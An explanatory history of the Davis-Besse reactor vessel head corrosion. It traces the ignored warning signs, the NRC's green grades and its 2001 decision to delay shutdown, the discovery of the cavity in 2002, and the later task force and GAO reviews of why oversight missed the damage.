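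The third sign came from the radiation monitors, which draw air from the containment building through filters and help detect coolant leaks. Workers normally changed the filters monthly. In late 1998 they began changing them weekly, and at times daily, because boric acid was clogging them. In May 1999 a reddish-brown material also appeared on the filters. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide (rust), which meant that something made of carbon steel was corroding inside the containment building. Because the particles were so fine, the laboratory judged that the rust had "probably" formed from "a very small steam leak".

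Plant staff treated the clogged filters as the problem. They moved the monitors' air intakes, which reduced the clogging but may also have made the monitors worse at detecting leaks. In August 1999 they installed four portable air-filtration units to catch the particles. The licence required a shutdown within six hours if both sets of monitors were out of service at the same time. This had happened at least twice, so the licensee asked the NRC to relax the rule, and the NRC agreed on 16 November 1999. Between 1998 and 2002 the monitors went out of service hundreds of times.

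The NRC's interim reviews, which filled the gap between SALP and the new process, covered only a small part of this evidence. In the review that ended on 31 January 1999, staff noted that unidentified leakage was more than half the permitted amount and that the coolers needed regular cleaning. They recommended no inspection, and the NRC's 26 March letter to the plant mentioned neither finding.

The next review covered February 1999 to January 2000, when the leak peaked and the rust appeared. The resident inspectors described the leak or its effects in five consecutive inspection reports during that period. In the last one, they wrote that the source of the rust was still unknown and that the plant planned thorough inspections during the next refuelling. The reviewers' list of issues included only two items from the five reports, both favourable. One credited the plant with shutting down early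 for the spring repairs, and the other with searching aggressively for the source of the filter clogging. The reviewers raised no concern about leakage.

### Would the leakage indicator have turned white?

The new process did not begin until April 2000, after the leak rate had fallen. The task force argued that if the leakage indicator had existed a year earlier, it would have turned white. Its reasoning was that green ended at half the licence limit, or 0.5 gpm, and leakage reached 0.8 gpm:

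0.8 ÷ 1 × 100 = 80 percent.

The indicator counted identified leakage, so it excluded the 0.8 gpm of unidentified leakage. Before the relief valves were modified in October 1998, any seepage past them went to a tank and counted as identified. Afterwards it went into the building's air and was no longer counted, so the indicator could have improved while the leak into the building grew.

The guideline's exception for plants that reported total leakage would not have helped much either, because the limit was 10 gpm and total leakage would have had to exceed 5 gpm to turn the indicator white. The task force's claim is true only for an indicator of unidentified leakage, which the NRC did not have.

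If one indicator had turned white, Davis-Besse would have moved from the first column of the Action Matrix to the second. NRC inspectors would have reviewed what the company was doing about the root cause, and the branch chief or the senior resident inspector would have met with it.

If leakage first passed 0.5 gpm in December 1998, the NRC would have known by 21 January 1999, when the quarter's data were due. If it passed 0.5 gpm in January, the NRC might not have known until 21 April, shortly before the plant shut down and repaired the relief valve piping. Inspectors would then have been investigating a leak whose main cause was known and would soon be repaired, and they could reasonably have closed the matter.

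Inspectors might also have kept investigating. Rust appeared on the filters in May 1999, the coolers still needed cleaning after the repair, and staff had inspected the control rod drive flanges during the shutdown without finding any leaks. An inspector with orders to find the root cause would have had good reason to ask what other sources remained. The task force thought that focused inspections of these symptoms might eventually have led the NRC to the head. That is plausible, but only if an inspector had continued after the plant offered a good explanation and the indicator returned to green.

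From May 1999 onwards, unidentified leakage was 0.1 to 0.3 gpm, or 10 to 30 percent of the limit. Even an indicator of unidentified leakage would therefore have been green for the whole time the new process was in force before the discovery.

### April 2000: fifteen gallons

The plant shut down to refuel in April 2000, in the first days of the new process. On 6 April an engineer began a checklist for boric acid corrosion, which nobody completed. He recorded heavy leakage from the holes at the base of the structure around the head and took the red and brown deposits as evidence of corrosion. He recommended a detailed inspection because the leakage had appeared since 1998.

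A report filed with it described the material as red-brown, up to about an inch and a half thick, and collected on the rim of the head. The writer estimated the total at 15 gallons, apparently all dry. The report included photographs. A later report, filed to decide what to do about the head, described "accumulation of boron" around the nozzles and attributed the boric acid on top of the insulation to leaking flanges.

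On the inspection tape, the camera operators talk of "mountains" and "piles" of boric acid. The camera sometimes got stuck in it. Near the centre of the head, deposits filled the two-inch gap between the steel and the insulation and hid some nozzles.

Five flanges looked as if they might be leaking, and staff confirmed that four were. The fifth was directly above nozzle 3, where the cavity was. Boric acid lay beneath that flange but not on its sides, and staff concluded that the drive was probably leaking too. The task force found no sign that anyone had considered whether the coolant was instead coming up from the nozzle below.

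Staff scraped and vacuumed the head through the holes, as they had in earlier shutdowns. This left a great deal of boric acid behind, so they washed the head with heated, pressurised water on 28 April. After one day, other workers removed the equipment without consulting the engineer in charge of the cleaning, and the head went back on the vessel on schedule. Boric acid still covered part of its centre. Engineers reported no damage to the surface, but the task force found no evidence that anyone had inspected the centre after the wash.

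The next day a staff newsletter announced that workers had successfully cleaned the head for the first time in the plant's history. Managers had cancelled the access openings in 1992 partly by citing three earlier successful cleanings, so at least one of the two claims was wrong. The plant's quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head thoroughly. The auditors told the task force that they had relied on the written report and not looked at the head or the tapes.

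In the same week that staff filmed the deposits, an NRC inspector watched tests nearby, on the weld between the dome and its rim. He also reviewed a report that boric acid was preventing staff from inspecting the bolts there. He considered the plant's response appropriate and later recalled nothing unusual. The NRC did not check on the thorough search for leaks that the plant had promised in 1999. As far as the task force could tell, the plant carried out only its routine inspections.

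### May 2000 to April 2002: green

In the first two years of the new process, NRC inspectors recorded many green findings at Davis-Besse, but none concerned the leak or the control of boric acid. The leakage indicator stayed green, and the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the plant was in the Licensee Response column, the best of the five.

In February 2001 an NRC team inspected how well the plant found and fixed its own problems. This was the inspection most likely to cover the vessel head, and the first of its kind in about two and a half years. The previous one, in August 1998, had not dealt with the leak or the head. The task force thought that understandable given how little was known then, but much more was on file by 2001.

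The team chose reports for closer study from a list of brief summaries of the plant's reports. The summary of the April 2000 report read, "Inspection of the reactor flange indicated boric acid leakage from the weep holes." Weep holes are the small openings at the base of the structure around the head. The summary did not mention that the material was red-brown, that there were 15 gallons of it or that photographs existed. The team did not choose the report, and no one at the regional office suggested looking at the leak, the coolers, the filters or the head. The branch chief, who supervised the resident inspectors, told the task force that he had not considered the leakage significant enough.

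The NRC issued the results on 27 March 2001. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the agency noted that the plant had needed to revise or add to several reports in the team's sample, but still concluded that problems were "properly identified, evaluated, and resolved". The team also commented favourably on how free staff felt to raise safety concerns. A month later, company managers told an NRC commissioner that staff had cleaned and visually inspected the head in previous refuelling shutdowns and found no cracks or leaks. In fact, staff had only partly cleaned it in each of the last three shutdowns.

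Workers found the cavity through the steel of the reactor's lid on 5 March 2002. In April, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC held a public meeting near the plant to present its assessment for the previous year. The organisation wrote that the NRC rated Davis-Besse "one of the top performing plants in the entire country". That wording comes from a critic and makes the grade sound rarer than it was. By the organisation's count, an average of about 80 of the country's 103 or so reactors were in the first column each quarter between 2000 and 2010.

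| Period | What was visible at the plant | The NRC's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 and 1997 | Light deposits on the head, some of them rust-red; about half the surface out of view | Last SALP grade: high level of performance |
| 1998 to January 1999 | More and redder deposits; acid destroys nuts on the spray valve; leakage passes 0.5 gpm; frequent cooler cleaning begins | Interim review notes the leakage and the coolers but recommends no inspection |
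| February 1999 to March 2000 | Leakage peaks at 0.8 gpm, then settles at 0.1 to 0.3 gpm; filters changed as often as daily; rust on the filters | Violation over the spray valve; interim review raises no concern about leakage |
| April 2000 | About 15 gallons of red-brown material; deposits block the view of some nozzles and remain after cleaning | New process begins; no finding about the head |
| May 2000 to February 2002 | Leakage still 0.1 to 0.3 gpm; nine more cooler cleanings | Green findings; green leakage indicator; favourable inspection of problem handling |
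| March and April 2002 | Cavity found | First column, presented at a public meeting |

### Who at the NRC knew

According to the task force, someone at the NRC would have had to connect three facts to conclude that a nozzle was leaking and the head was corroding. Coolant had been leaking inside the containment building for years, and the plant could not find the source. Carbon steel was corroding somewhere in the building. Staff had also found substantial boric acid on the head in three consecutive refuelling shutdowns, and flange leaks did not explain it. By the April 2000 refuelling, the resident inspectors knew most, and perhaps all, of this.

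The senior resident inspector, who had investigated the spray valve, knew about boric acid on the head when that shutdown began. He told the task force that he remembered white crystals and nothing to suggest a large amount. He expected the plant to deal with them properly because he had thought well of its boric acid programme the year before, and he did not follow the matter up or tell his supervisor. He was not sure which of the plant's reports he had read, which matters because one gave the colour and the 15 gallons and the other described only an accumulation. His memory of white crystals is hard to reconcile with a photograph published by GAO, whose caption says it shows rust and boric acid on the head "as shown to resident inspector" during that shutdown.

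His branch chief did not hear about the head from him but knew a great deal about the leak. The chief recorded the cooler cleanings and filter changes in his daily logbook many times over about three years. When he asked about them on visits to the plant, he heard plausible explanations, usually involving the flanges or the relief valves. He said he normally raised most such matters at the region's daily staff meeting, which the regional administrator and other senior managers routinely attended.

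The senior managers remembered much less. One recalled the 1999 filter trouble because it had triggered time-limited conditions in the plant's licence. Another had heard about the cooler cleaning in a briefing before a site visit. The rest did not remember hearing about any of it. No regional manager told the inspectors to look into the leak, and regional staff said they had not regarded it as a potentially significant safety issue because it was below the licence limit and the plant could account for it.

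GAO concluded that the inspectors had not fully passed on what they saw to colleagues who might have recognised its importance. NRC officials told GAO that even if the inspectors had done so, the agency would have acted only if it judged the signs to be a significant safety concern.

Each plant had a project manager at NRC headquarters who handled changes to its licence. Nine people held the post for Davis-Besse between 1990 and 2001, and only one of those the task force interviewed remembered any discussion of the leak. That manager had heard about the boric acid and the cooler cleaning on the region's morning calls in 1999 and assumed that the regional staff were watching the plant's response. When the NRC relaxed the licence rule on the radiation monitors that November, the project manager handling the change did not know that boric acid and rust had made the monitors highly unreliable.

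## The delayed shutdown and the discovery of the cavity, 2001 to 2004

In spring 2001, while every grade at Davis-Besse was green, workers inspecting Oconee, another company's plant in South Carolina, found large circumferential cracks in several vessel head nozzles. Such cracks could make a nozzle break off, and in 1993 the American owners' groups had called them improbable. Babcock & Wilcox had built the reactors at both plants. The finding at Oconee started the search that led to the cavity at Davis-Besse.

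### Bulletin 2001-01

The industry and the NRC sorted the country's 69 operating pressurized water reactors by how similar they were to Oconee. They compared how long and how hot each had run, since both seemed to be related to cracking. Five reactors at three sites had already found cracks. Another seven at five sites, including Davis-Besse, had found none but were highly susceptible.

On 8 August 2001 the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, "Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles". Licensees had 30 days to describe their plans to inspect the nozzles before 31 December, or to explain why their reactors would remain safe until they did inspect. Bulletins cover more urgent matters than generic letters do, but while a licensee must answer a bulletin, it need not follow the recommendations.

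The owners of all but two of the highly susceptible reactors planned to inspect them by the end of the year. The owner of D.C. Cook 2 in Michigan proposed mid-January 2002, and the NRC agreed because the reactor had been shut down for about a month that autumn and had run for less time. FirstEnergy proposed to inspect Davis-Besse in April 2002, during the refuelling shutdown scheduled to start on 31 March. It argued that the head met the NRC's requirements and would continue to meet them until then.

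### The order that the NRC did not issue

NRC staff thought Davis-Besse was probably leaking already. According to GAO, all six other Babcock & Wilcox reactors had cracked nozzles and leaks. GAO counted circumferential cracks at three of the six, while the NRC task force counted five by the end of November. FirstEnergy had not recently looked at all its nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leakage were likely.

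The plant would have had to shut down within 36 hours of a confirmed nozzle leak, but nobody could confirm a leak without shutting it down. GAO called this a "Catch-22", because NRC officials had decided that cracks at other plants and a manager's opinion were not enough proof. NRC staff instead drafted a shutdown order on the ground that a potentially hazardous condition might exist. In its comments on GAO's draft report, the NRC (2004) said that nobody had raised a legal objection to the order and that it had not dropped the order for lack of a legal basis. GAO accepted this and recorded that the agency had dropped the order because it believed the risk was acceptable.

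The NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history. That was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in 1987, after the agency found control room staff asleep. It had no specific procedure for deciding whether to order a shutdown, so the staff used Regulatory Guide 1.174, their guide for judging requests for licence changes. The guide had been in force only since 1998. A senior NRC official told GAO that Davis-Besse was really the first operational decision on which the agency had tried this method, and that it served as a "learning tool".

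The guide set out five principles. Applied to Davis-Besse, they were that the plant would meet the requirements for inspecting the head, keep enough layers of protection, keep enough safety margin, add little to the chance of core damage, and monitor the head and nozzles. The guide did not rank the principles or include instructions for the staff on what to do if a plant failed some of them.

In mid-September the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only the first principle. The inspection rules did not require anyone to remove the insulation, so a plant could obey them without seeing all its nozzles. The staff therefore could not be sure of the layers of protection, the safety margin or the monitoring. They thought the estimated chance of core damage was close to unacceptable and very uncertain. By the end of November they had decided that the plant probably failed the first principle too,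 and they told senior officials and the commissioners' assistants so in briefings on 29 and 30 November. The NRC told GAO in 2004 that its staff had believed the plant met the regulations, but the briefing slides from the week of the decision show that they thought it probably did not.

At about the same time, NRC officials told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. The company replied the next day with several offers:

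- It would move the refuelling shutdown forward from 31 March to 16 February at the latest.
- It would lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F, to slow the cracking.
- It would assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle came off.

FirstEnergy also had to examine every nozzle with methods that could detect cracks inside the metal.

The temperature cut was of little use. One NRC official told GAO that such a small change over seven weeks would hardly affect the cracks, and called the measures "window dressing". The staff thought the operator would reduce the risk significantly, but learned after the decision that the company had meant to give the job to someone who already had other duties. The most useful concession was the earlier shutdown date, which cut the delay beyond the NRC's deadline from three months to about seven weeks.

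NRC managers asked the staff whether they were worried about the plant running until mid-February. Some were, but none told the managers that the cracks were likely to be bad enough for a nozzle to come off. The NRC accepted the offer on 4 December 2001.

The NRC kept no record of the meeting at which it made the decision, although its own rules called for one. GAO found no analysis of how FirstEnergy's offers changed the verdict on the five principles. The agency had promised to send the company a written assessment soon, but did not send it until 3 December 2002, after its own task force had pointed out that it was missing. About four pages of it dealt with the decision.

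The gap in the record makes it hard to test the most serious charge against the agency. In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had made its decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied it, and GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute the denial. FirstEnergy certainly had money at stake, though that does not establish the NRC's motive. GAO reports that the company spent $23 million on replacement power during the 42-day refuelling shutdown in 2000, or about $550,000 a day.

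### The risk estimate

NRC officials disagreed about how much the estimate of core damage had mattered. Some told GAO they had accepted the February date largely because of it. Another said he had ignored it, though he thought many of the staff had relied on it. A third favoured the shutdown order because he did not think the data on cracking were good enough for any such estimate.

The staff first estimated how often a nozzle would break off and open a hole about 2 to 4 inches wide, a "medium break" in the language of reactor accidents. They put this at 2 chances in 100 a year. FirstEnergy supplied the second number, the chance that such a break would lead to core damage, which was 0.0027. Multiplying the two gives

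0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500.

They then allowed for the fact that the plant would run for only about seven weeks past the deadline, which they treated as a tenth of a year:

0.000054 × 0.1 ≈ 0.000005, or about 1 in 200,000.

The period from 31 December to 16 February is 47 days, closer to 0.13 of a year, which would give about 1 in 140,000. The difference is minor next to the main dispute, about which of the two results the staff should have compared with the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174.

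| Added chance of core damage a year | What the NRC would normally do |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million or less | Consider the change without further analysis |
| Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 | Consider it, with further analysis |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Refuse it |

GAO used the first result, which was more than five times the limit for refusal. It would also have roughly doubled the plant's normal risk of core damage, which earlier studies had put at between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 15,150 a year. The NRC replied that this number was only an intermediate step. It argued that nobody had proposed running the plant for a year without an inspection, and that it made no sense for a method to give the same answer for seven weeks as for a year. Averaged over the year, the added risk was about 5 in a million, which fell in the middle band.

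GAO's three outside consultants, John Lee and Gary Was of the University of Michigan and Thomas Pigford of the University of California, Berkeley, objected that averaging over a long enough time could make any risk look small. They compared the NRC to a driver who does 100 miles per hour for a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage for the rest and claims an average speed of 10. GAO also reported that it had found no trace of the annual average in the NRC's files before February 2004, by which time the consultants had already challenged the first figure.

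Seven weeks of exposure are less dangerous than a year, as the NRC said, but the guide's limits apply to lasting changes to a plant. A temporary risk needs a limit on the total chance of harm while it lasts. One official involved in the decision pointed GAO to guidance that set such a limit, which the NRC used for requests to relax technical specifications. Under that guidance, an increase above 1 in 2 million was unacceptable, and the staff's estimate for the seven weeks was ten times that. The NRC did not consider the guidance directly relevant, and its officials said the agency had allowed much higher temporary risks at other plants. But nobody had written down in 2001 why this one was acceptable.

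Whichever limit applied, the staff had not worked out how uncertain the estimate was. The consultants thought the margin of error would have been so wide that the number was of little use. A more basic fault was that the staff had counted only accidents in which a circumferential crack grew until a nozzle came off. They left out corrosion of the head, which was the greater danger at Davis-Besse.

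The NRC and GAO disagreed about whether agency staff could have known of the corrosion. The NRC argued that any such estimate assumes complete and accurate information from the licensee, and that its staff understood FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head in earlier shutdowns. At the six sister plants, leaking nozzles had left small amounts of dry crystals and no corrosion. The agency believed severe corrosion required both a long leak and a thick crust of boric acid. GAO replied that a 1987 Westinghouse report had recorded corrosion of about 4.8 inches a year in tests without any crust. It also cited an internal NRC memo from December 1994. The memo acknowledged that a cracked nozzle could lead to corrosion of the head but put any threat to its strength at least six to nine years away, and seven years had passed by 2001.

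The staff had some reason to doubt what FirstEnergy told them. They judged the company's records of the 1998 and 2000 head inspections so poor that they gave those inspections no credit, which raised the estimate. They gave credit for the 1996 inspection, in which staff had seen little more than half of the surface. They did not ask for the inspection results and check them independently. The task force found that FirstEnergy's answers to the bulletin were inconsistent with the plant's records, and that the NRC might have found the damage a few months earlier if it had known what was in those records. GAO agreed, but added that some NRC officials already had part of this information and that the agency could have asked for the rest.

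In its defence, the NRC also pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion. That is very likely true, since the damage had taken years, but waiting meant that the reactor ran for seven more weeks with a cavity in its head that the agency did not know about. GAO did not say that the decision was wrong, given what the NRC knew at the time. It criticised the agency for using guidance meant for something else, following it loosely, relying on a faulty estimate and documenting the decision too poorly for anyone to check.

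### The nozzle that tipped

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head and 15 five-gallon buckets of it from the containment air coolers, last cleaned in May 2001. They found through-wall cracks in three nozzles, one of which also had the beginnings of a circumferential crack. The cracks were about what NRC staff had predicted. If the inspection had ended there, it might only have confirmed the concern raised by Oconee.

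Staff discovered the cavity during the repair of nozzle 3. As workers withdrew the equipment they had used to machine the nozzle, the nozzle tipped towards the downhill side of the dome. It should have fitted tightly in several inches of steel. Staff examined the metal next to it and found a hole with a surface area of about 20 to 30 square inches, which went through all 6.63 inches of the carbon steel to the stainless steel lining. The task force dates the discovery to 5 March, and GAO to 7 March.

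The lining was about three-sixteenths of an inch thick and was not designed to hold pressure. For an unknown length of time, it had held back water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch over an area that the NRC later put at 16.5 square inches, a force of about 35,000 pounds. The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. Workers later found a much smaller cavity beside another of the leaking nozzles.

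FirstEnergy concluded that nozzle 3 had probably been leaking for six to eight years. It estimated the leak at 0.025 gpm, or 36 gallons a day, which is 2.5 percent of the licence limit on unidentified leakage. If that estimate is right, by GAO's figures the leak explains only about an eighth to a quarter of the rise in unidentified leakage that remained after the 1999 repairs. Anyone investigating the extra leakage might have found other sources first and stopped looking before reaching the head.

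The NRC sent an inspection team on 12 March. It later accepted the company's account of how the cavity formed as plausible, but said in its restart records that the order and speed of the steps remained uncertain because there was no direct physical evidence (NRC, 2004).

In May 2004 the NRC published a preliminary estimate that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months after 16 February 2002 before the head failed. It warned that the cracks in the lining were complicated and that nobody knew the rates of corrosion and cracking well. FirstEnergy had originally wanted to run until 31 March 2002, about two weeks before the low end of that range.

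### How close the plant came to an accident

The NRC also measured severity through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which it set up in 1979 to estimate how close real events came to damaging a reactor's core. Analysts enter the plant's faults into a risk model and calculate how much they raised the chance of core damage. The NRC counts an event as a precursor at a probability of at least 1 in 1 million, and as a "significant" precursor at 1 in 1,000 or more.

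The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* of 31 January 2005 put the increase in the probability of core damage at Davis-Besse at 6 in 1,000 over the year before the shutdown. The figure covers the damaged head and two other faults, which staff found in autumn 2002 while the plant was shut. After a large leak, emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank, and when that runs out they recirculate water from a sump on the containment floor. At Davis-Besse, unsuitable paint and loose insulation could have blocked the screen over the sump, and fibres in the water could have wrecked the high-pressure injection pumps. The paint and the pump design dated from the plant's construction, and no performance indicator had revealed either problem.

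For the head, the analysts asked experts to estimate how large the cavity might have been a year before the discovery. They combined these estimates with a range of corrosion and cracking rates, then ran the model many times to see how often the lining would have given way and how big the break would have been. They also included the chance that a cracked nozzle would come off.

| Size of break | Chance in a normal year | Estimated chance with the damaged head |
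|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 2,000 | 17 in 100 |
| Medium | 1 in 25,000 | 1.5 in 100 |
| Large | 1 in 200,000 | 3 in 100 |

Added together, the figures on the right mean that the plant had roughly a one in five chance of losing coolant through a break in the head that year. Most such breaks would have been small, and the plant had equipment to deal with them. The greatest danger of core damage came from a large break followed by a blocked sump. The analysts put the chance of a blockage at 0.2, and the chance that the cooling could not be kept going despite it at 0.8:

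0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048.

This one sequence accounts for about four-fifths of the total.

The estimate relies partly on expert judgement about a cavity nobody had seen growing, so it is sensitive to its assumptions. It ranged from 2 to 30 in 1,000 when the analysts varied their assumptions about the sump, and from 3 to 20 in 1,000 when they varied those about the head. All of these values are above the threshold for a significant precursor. The calculation does not cover a release of radioactivity, since the containment building was intact.

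The preliminary version of the analysis gave the same figure. Only four events since 1979 had scored higher, according to a note that the NRC (2004) issued with that version. The highest was the Three Mile Island accident, followed by a loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse in 1985. The other two were at North Carolina plants, Brunswick in 1981 and Shearon Harris in 1991.

The figure of 6 in 1,000 is about 110 times the 1 in 18,500 a year that the staff worked out in 2001, but it includes problems with the sump and the pumps that nobody knew about then, so the ratio is not a fair measure of the staff's error. For the damaged head alone, the final analysis gives only a lower bound of more than 1 in 10,000, about twice the 2001 figure. The staff's mistake was to leave out the corrosion, but the part they did model holds up well. They put the chance of a nozzle coming off at 2 in 100 a year, and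 the later analysis halved it to 1 in 100.

### The colour of the finding

Under the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC eventually rated the damaged head Red, its worst colour, the sump Yellow and the pumps White. It assessed each fault separately. The precursor analysis combined all three in one calculation, and its risk estimate was much higher than that for any single fault. Each fault made the others worse, since a hole in the head is far more dangerous at a plant whose emergency pumps may fail.

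The NRC sent FirstEnergy a letter with a preliminary Red rating in February 2003 and made the rating final that May, nearly 15 months after workers had found the cavity. The agency used colours to decide how closely to watch a plant, and Red was the worst. By the time the rating was final, Davis-Besse had been shut for over a year and the NRC was already watching it as closely as it could.

The NRC had not waited for it. It moved Davis-Besse into a special oversight process for plants in extended shutdown, and set up a panel of officials from headquarters, the Region III office and the resident inspectors' office at the plant. The guidance for these panels was written for plants that already had a significant performance problem as the Reactor Oversight Process defined it. Davis-Besse did not meet that criterion because its record was green, but the agency used the process anyway. The NRC's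 task force recommended changing the guidance to allow panels for plants without such a problem, and the NRC made the change in October 2003.

### Restart, penalties and prosecutions

Before the plant could restart, the panel required FirstEnergy to replace the head, check other safety equipment, correct the programmes that had allowed the corrosion, and show that it was ready to run the plant again. The company bought an unused head from the cancelled Midland plant in Michigan and installed it, at a total cost of about $47 million. It also replaced Davis-Besse's management.

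When NRC inspectors reviewed the company's handling of faults in 2003, they found that it had repeatedly failed to identify problems and stop them recurring, and that some of its evaluations started from "preconceived conclusions". Few of the corrections had been in place long enough to judge. The NRC closed this restart item in March 2004, citing some improvements and the company's plans for more.

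Evidence on staff attitudes was also mixed. About 95 percent of workers surveyed said they understood their duty to raise safety concerns. In another survey, in November 2003, about 17 percent thought managers cared more about cost and schedule than about safety and quality. As late as February 2004, the NRC doubted that the improvements would last.

The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, two years after the discovery, on condition that the company pay for an independent assessment of its safety culture every year for five years. An order that year modified the plant's licence, and the NRC's web page *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* lists the order's requirements as completed. GAO, which did not review the restart decision, estimated that the shutdown cost about $640 million, including $293 million for operations, maintenance and equipment and $348 million for replacement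 power. An ordinary refuelling shutdown cost about $60 million.

In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, less than 1 percent of what the shutdown had cost. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department. Under such an agreement, prosecutors suspend a criminal case as long as the company keeps to the terms. The company accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing that the plant could safely run past 31 December 2001. Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor over what the company had told the NRC in autumn 2001. Juries convicted one employee in 2007 and the other in 2008, and acquitted the contractor.

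## Why the grades missed the damage: the reviews of 2002 to 2004

The criminal cases dealt with what FirstEnergy told the NRC in the autumn of 2001, when the corrosion was already years old. The NRC had rated the plant highly throughout those years. Its own task force and GAO both examined how that had happened. They agreed that the NRC should have found the damage earlier but differed on how much of its oversight needed to change.

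### What the reviews concluded

On 15 May 2002, ten weeks after the discovery, William Travers appointed Arthur Howell to lead the Lessons-Learned Task Force. One group examined the plant and how the NRC had inspected and assessed it. The other studied the rules, industry guidance, research and foreign experience. The task force visited Davis-Besse three times between 10 June and 21 July. It also interviewed NRC staff from headquarters and all four regions, and talked to industry bodies and the French regulator. It left the detailed study of the cracking and corrosion to other NRC staff, and mostly did not review the agency's actions after the discovery.

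The task force gave three reasons why nobody had prevented the damage:

- The NRC, the plant and the industry had not properly reviewed and followed up what had happened at other reactors.
- Davis-Besse had not made sure that safety problems got the attention they needed.
- The NRC had not put together the information it had, or could have had, when it assessed the plant.

The task force made 51 recommendations to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* web page, a team of senior managers endorsed 49 of them on 26 November 2002. The managers sorted these into four groups, covering stress corrosion cracking, the use of operating experience, guidance for inspectors and assessors, and the rules on barrier integrity. They also gave each one a priority. Only those with the highest priority got their own action plans, and the responsible offices were to handle the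 others as part of their ordinary work.

GAO staff read the NRC's inspection reports and assessments for 1998 to 2001, the company's analyses of the causes, and both reports by the NRC's Inspector General. They also walked through the plant and interviewed the resident inspector, regional officials, county officials and public interest groups.

In May 2004 GAO concluded that the NRC's inspections and assessments had given the agency inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. GAO thought the steps the NRC had since taken made another badly corroded vessel head unlikely for some time. GAO was less confident about other kinds of incidents, because it found three weaknesses that the NRC had no plans to address. The agency had no good way to detect early signs of declining safety at a plant, no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown, and no systematic way to check after an incident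 whether its remedies had solved the underlying problem.

Both reviews arranged their findings mainly by programme and process, but their evidence can also be sorted by how the grades missed the damage. A grading system has a blind spot if a hazard can grow while every indicator stays in its acceptable band, and Davis-Besse revealed several.

### Limits set far above the dangerous leak

The thresholds for the leakage indicator came from a licence limit, which sets the leak rate at which an operator must act. The damage at Davis-Besse depended much more on where the coolant went and whether it stayed wet than on how fast it leaked. Even an indicator based on unidentified leakage would have stayed green after May 1999.

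The alarms had the same weakness. Regulatory Guide 1.45, which the NRC issued in 1973, recommended instruments that would sound an alarm if the flow into the collecting sumps and tanks rose by 0.5 to 1 gpm. FirstEnergy later estimated that nozzle 3 had leaked about 0.025 gpm:

0.025 ÷ 0.5 = 0.05, or one-twentieth of the smallest rise in that range.

Neither the guide nor the plant's licence covered leakage that rose well above its usual level but stayed below 1 gpm, and neither specified how operators should respond to an alarm. The plant's own criterion for concern, 0.75 gpm, was also a fixed number. The task force thought it should have reflected how far leakage had departed from its long-term average. For example, a rule requiring an investigation at twice the average would have applied after the 1999 repairs, when leakage was three to five times the average.

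Davis-Besse's containment air coolers were a more sensitive leak detector, but nobody used them as one. The Electric Power Research Institute's 1995 corrosion guidebook listed a loss of cooler performance as a way to detect leaks below about 0.1 gpm, and suggested measuring the boric acid in the water that condensed on the coolers.

People at the plant had already seen a corrosive leak foul the coolers. In early 1992, staff traced a rise in leakage to a flange on the vent pipe from the vessel head to a steam generator. They and the NRC's senior resident inspector noticed boric acid on the cooler coils. Staff expected negligible corrosion and put off the repair for about a year, during which the acid ate about an inch and an eighth into the metal.

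When the coolers fouled again in 1998, an engineer tracked the air pressure in them to schedule the next cleaning. The data could have served as a rough record of the leak, but the NRC's indicators did not include them.

The task force recommended that the NRC set action levels for unidentified leakage that would identify adverse trends and trigger closer NRC involvement as leakage rose. It also asked the agency to decide whether plants should install monitors on critical components that could detect leaks far below 1 gpm. These proposals implied that the existing limit was based on the wrong measure for finding small leaks. Even with these changes, inspectors would still have had to distinguish a small dangerous leak from several small harmless ones.

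### Steel that no indicator measured

Many of the NRC's indicators counted events, such as sudden shutdowns or failures of safety equipment. A corroding vessel head causes no such event until it breaks. The two indicators for barrier integrity did not measure the thickness or condition of the steel. The agency relied on periodic examinations to check the steel, and the engineering code let examiners leave the insulation in place.

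Anyone who did look needed to know where damage was likely. The task force compiled reports of boric acid leaks and corrosion at 73 American pressurized water reactors from 1986 to early 2002. Babcock & Wilcox plants made up less than 10 percent of the sample but accounted for 9 of the 15 reports of leaks from control rod drives. All the Babcock & Wilcox plants had found axial cracks in their nozzles, and about 6 percent of all their nozzles had cracked all the way through.

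The task force also found that a larger share of the nozzles near the centre of the head had cracked than of those near the edge. Staff at Davis-Besse and the NRC had believed the opposite, because the stresses are greater at the edge. Some managers and staff at the plant gave this belief as a reason they could leave boric acid near the centre. A 1994 NRC technical report had already indicated that the edge nozzles at Babcock & Wilcox plants were not more prone to cracking, but the Davis-Besse staff the task force interviewed did not know about the report.

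The NRC's programme for safety problems that affected many plants was also poorly suited to slow deterioration. To become a "generic issue", a problem normally had to cross a threshold based on the estimated chance of core damage or a large release of radioactivity. The task force noted that nozzle cracking and corrosion were hard to assess in this way because they do not happen at random. The only generic issue to cover either was an older one, partly about corroded bolts, which the agency closed in 1991.

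The classification mattered because NRC staff had to verify that licensees had carried out the remedy for a generic issue and that it worked. Verification was optional for bulletins and generic letters, such as the 1988 letter on boric acid corrosion. The NRC identified 19 to 56 generic issues in most years between 1983 and 1991, but an average of 3.4 a year from 1992 to 2001. Some staff thought the programme too slow to be useful and sent out notices instead.

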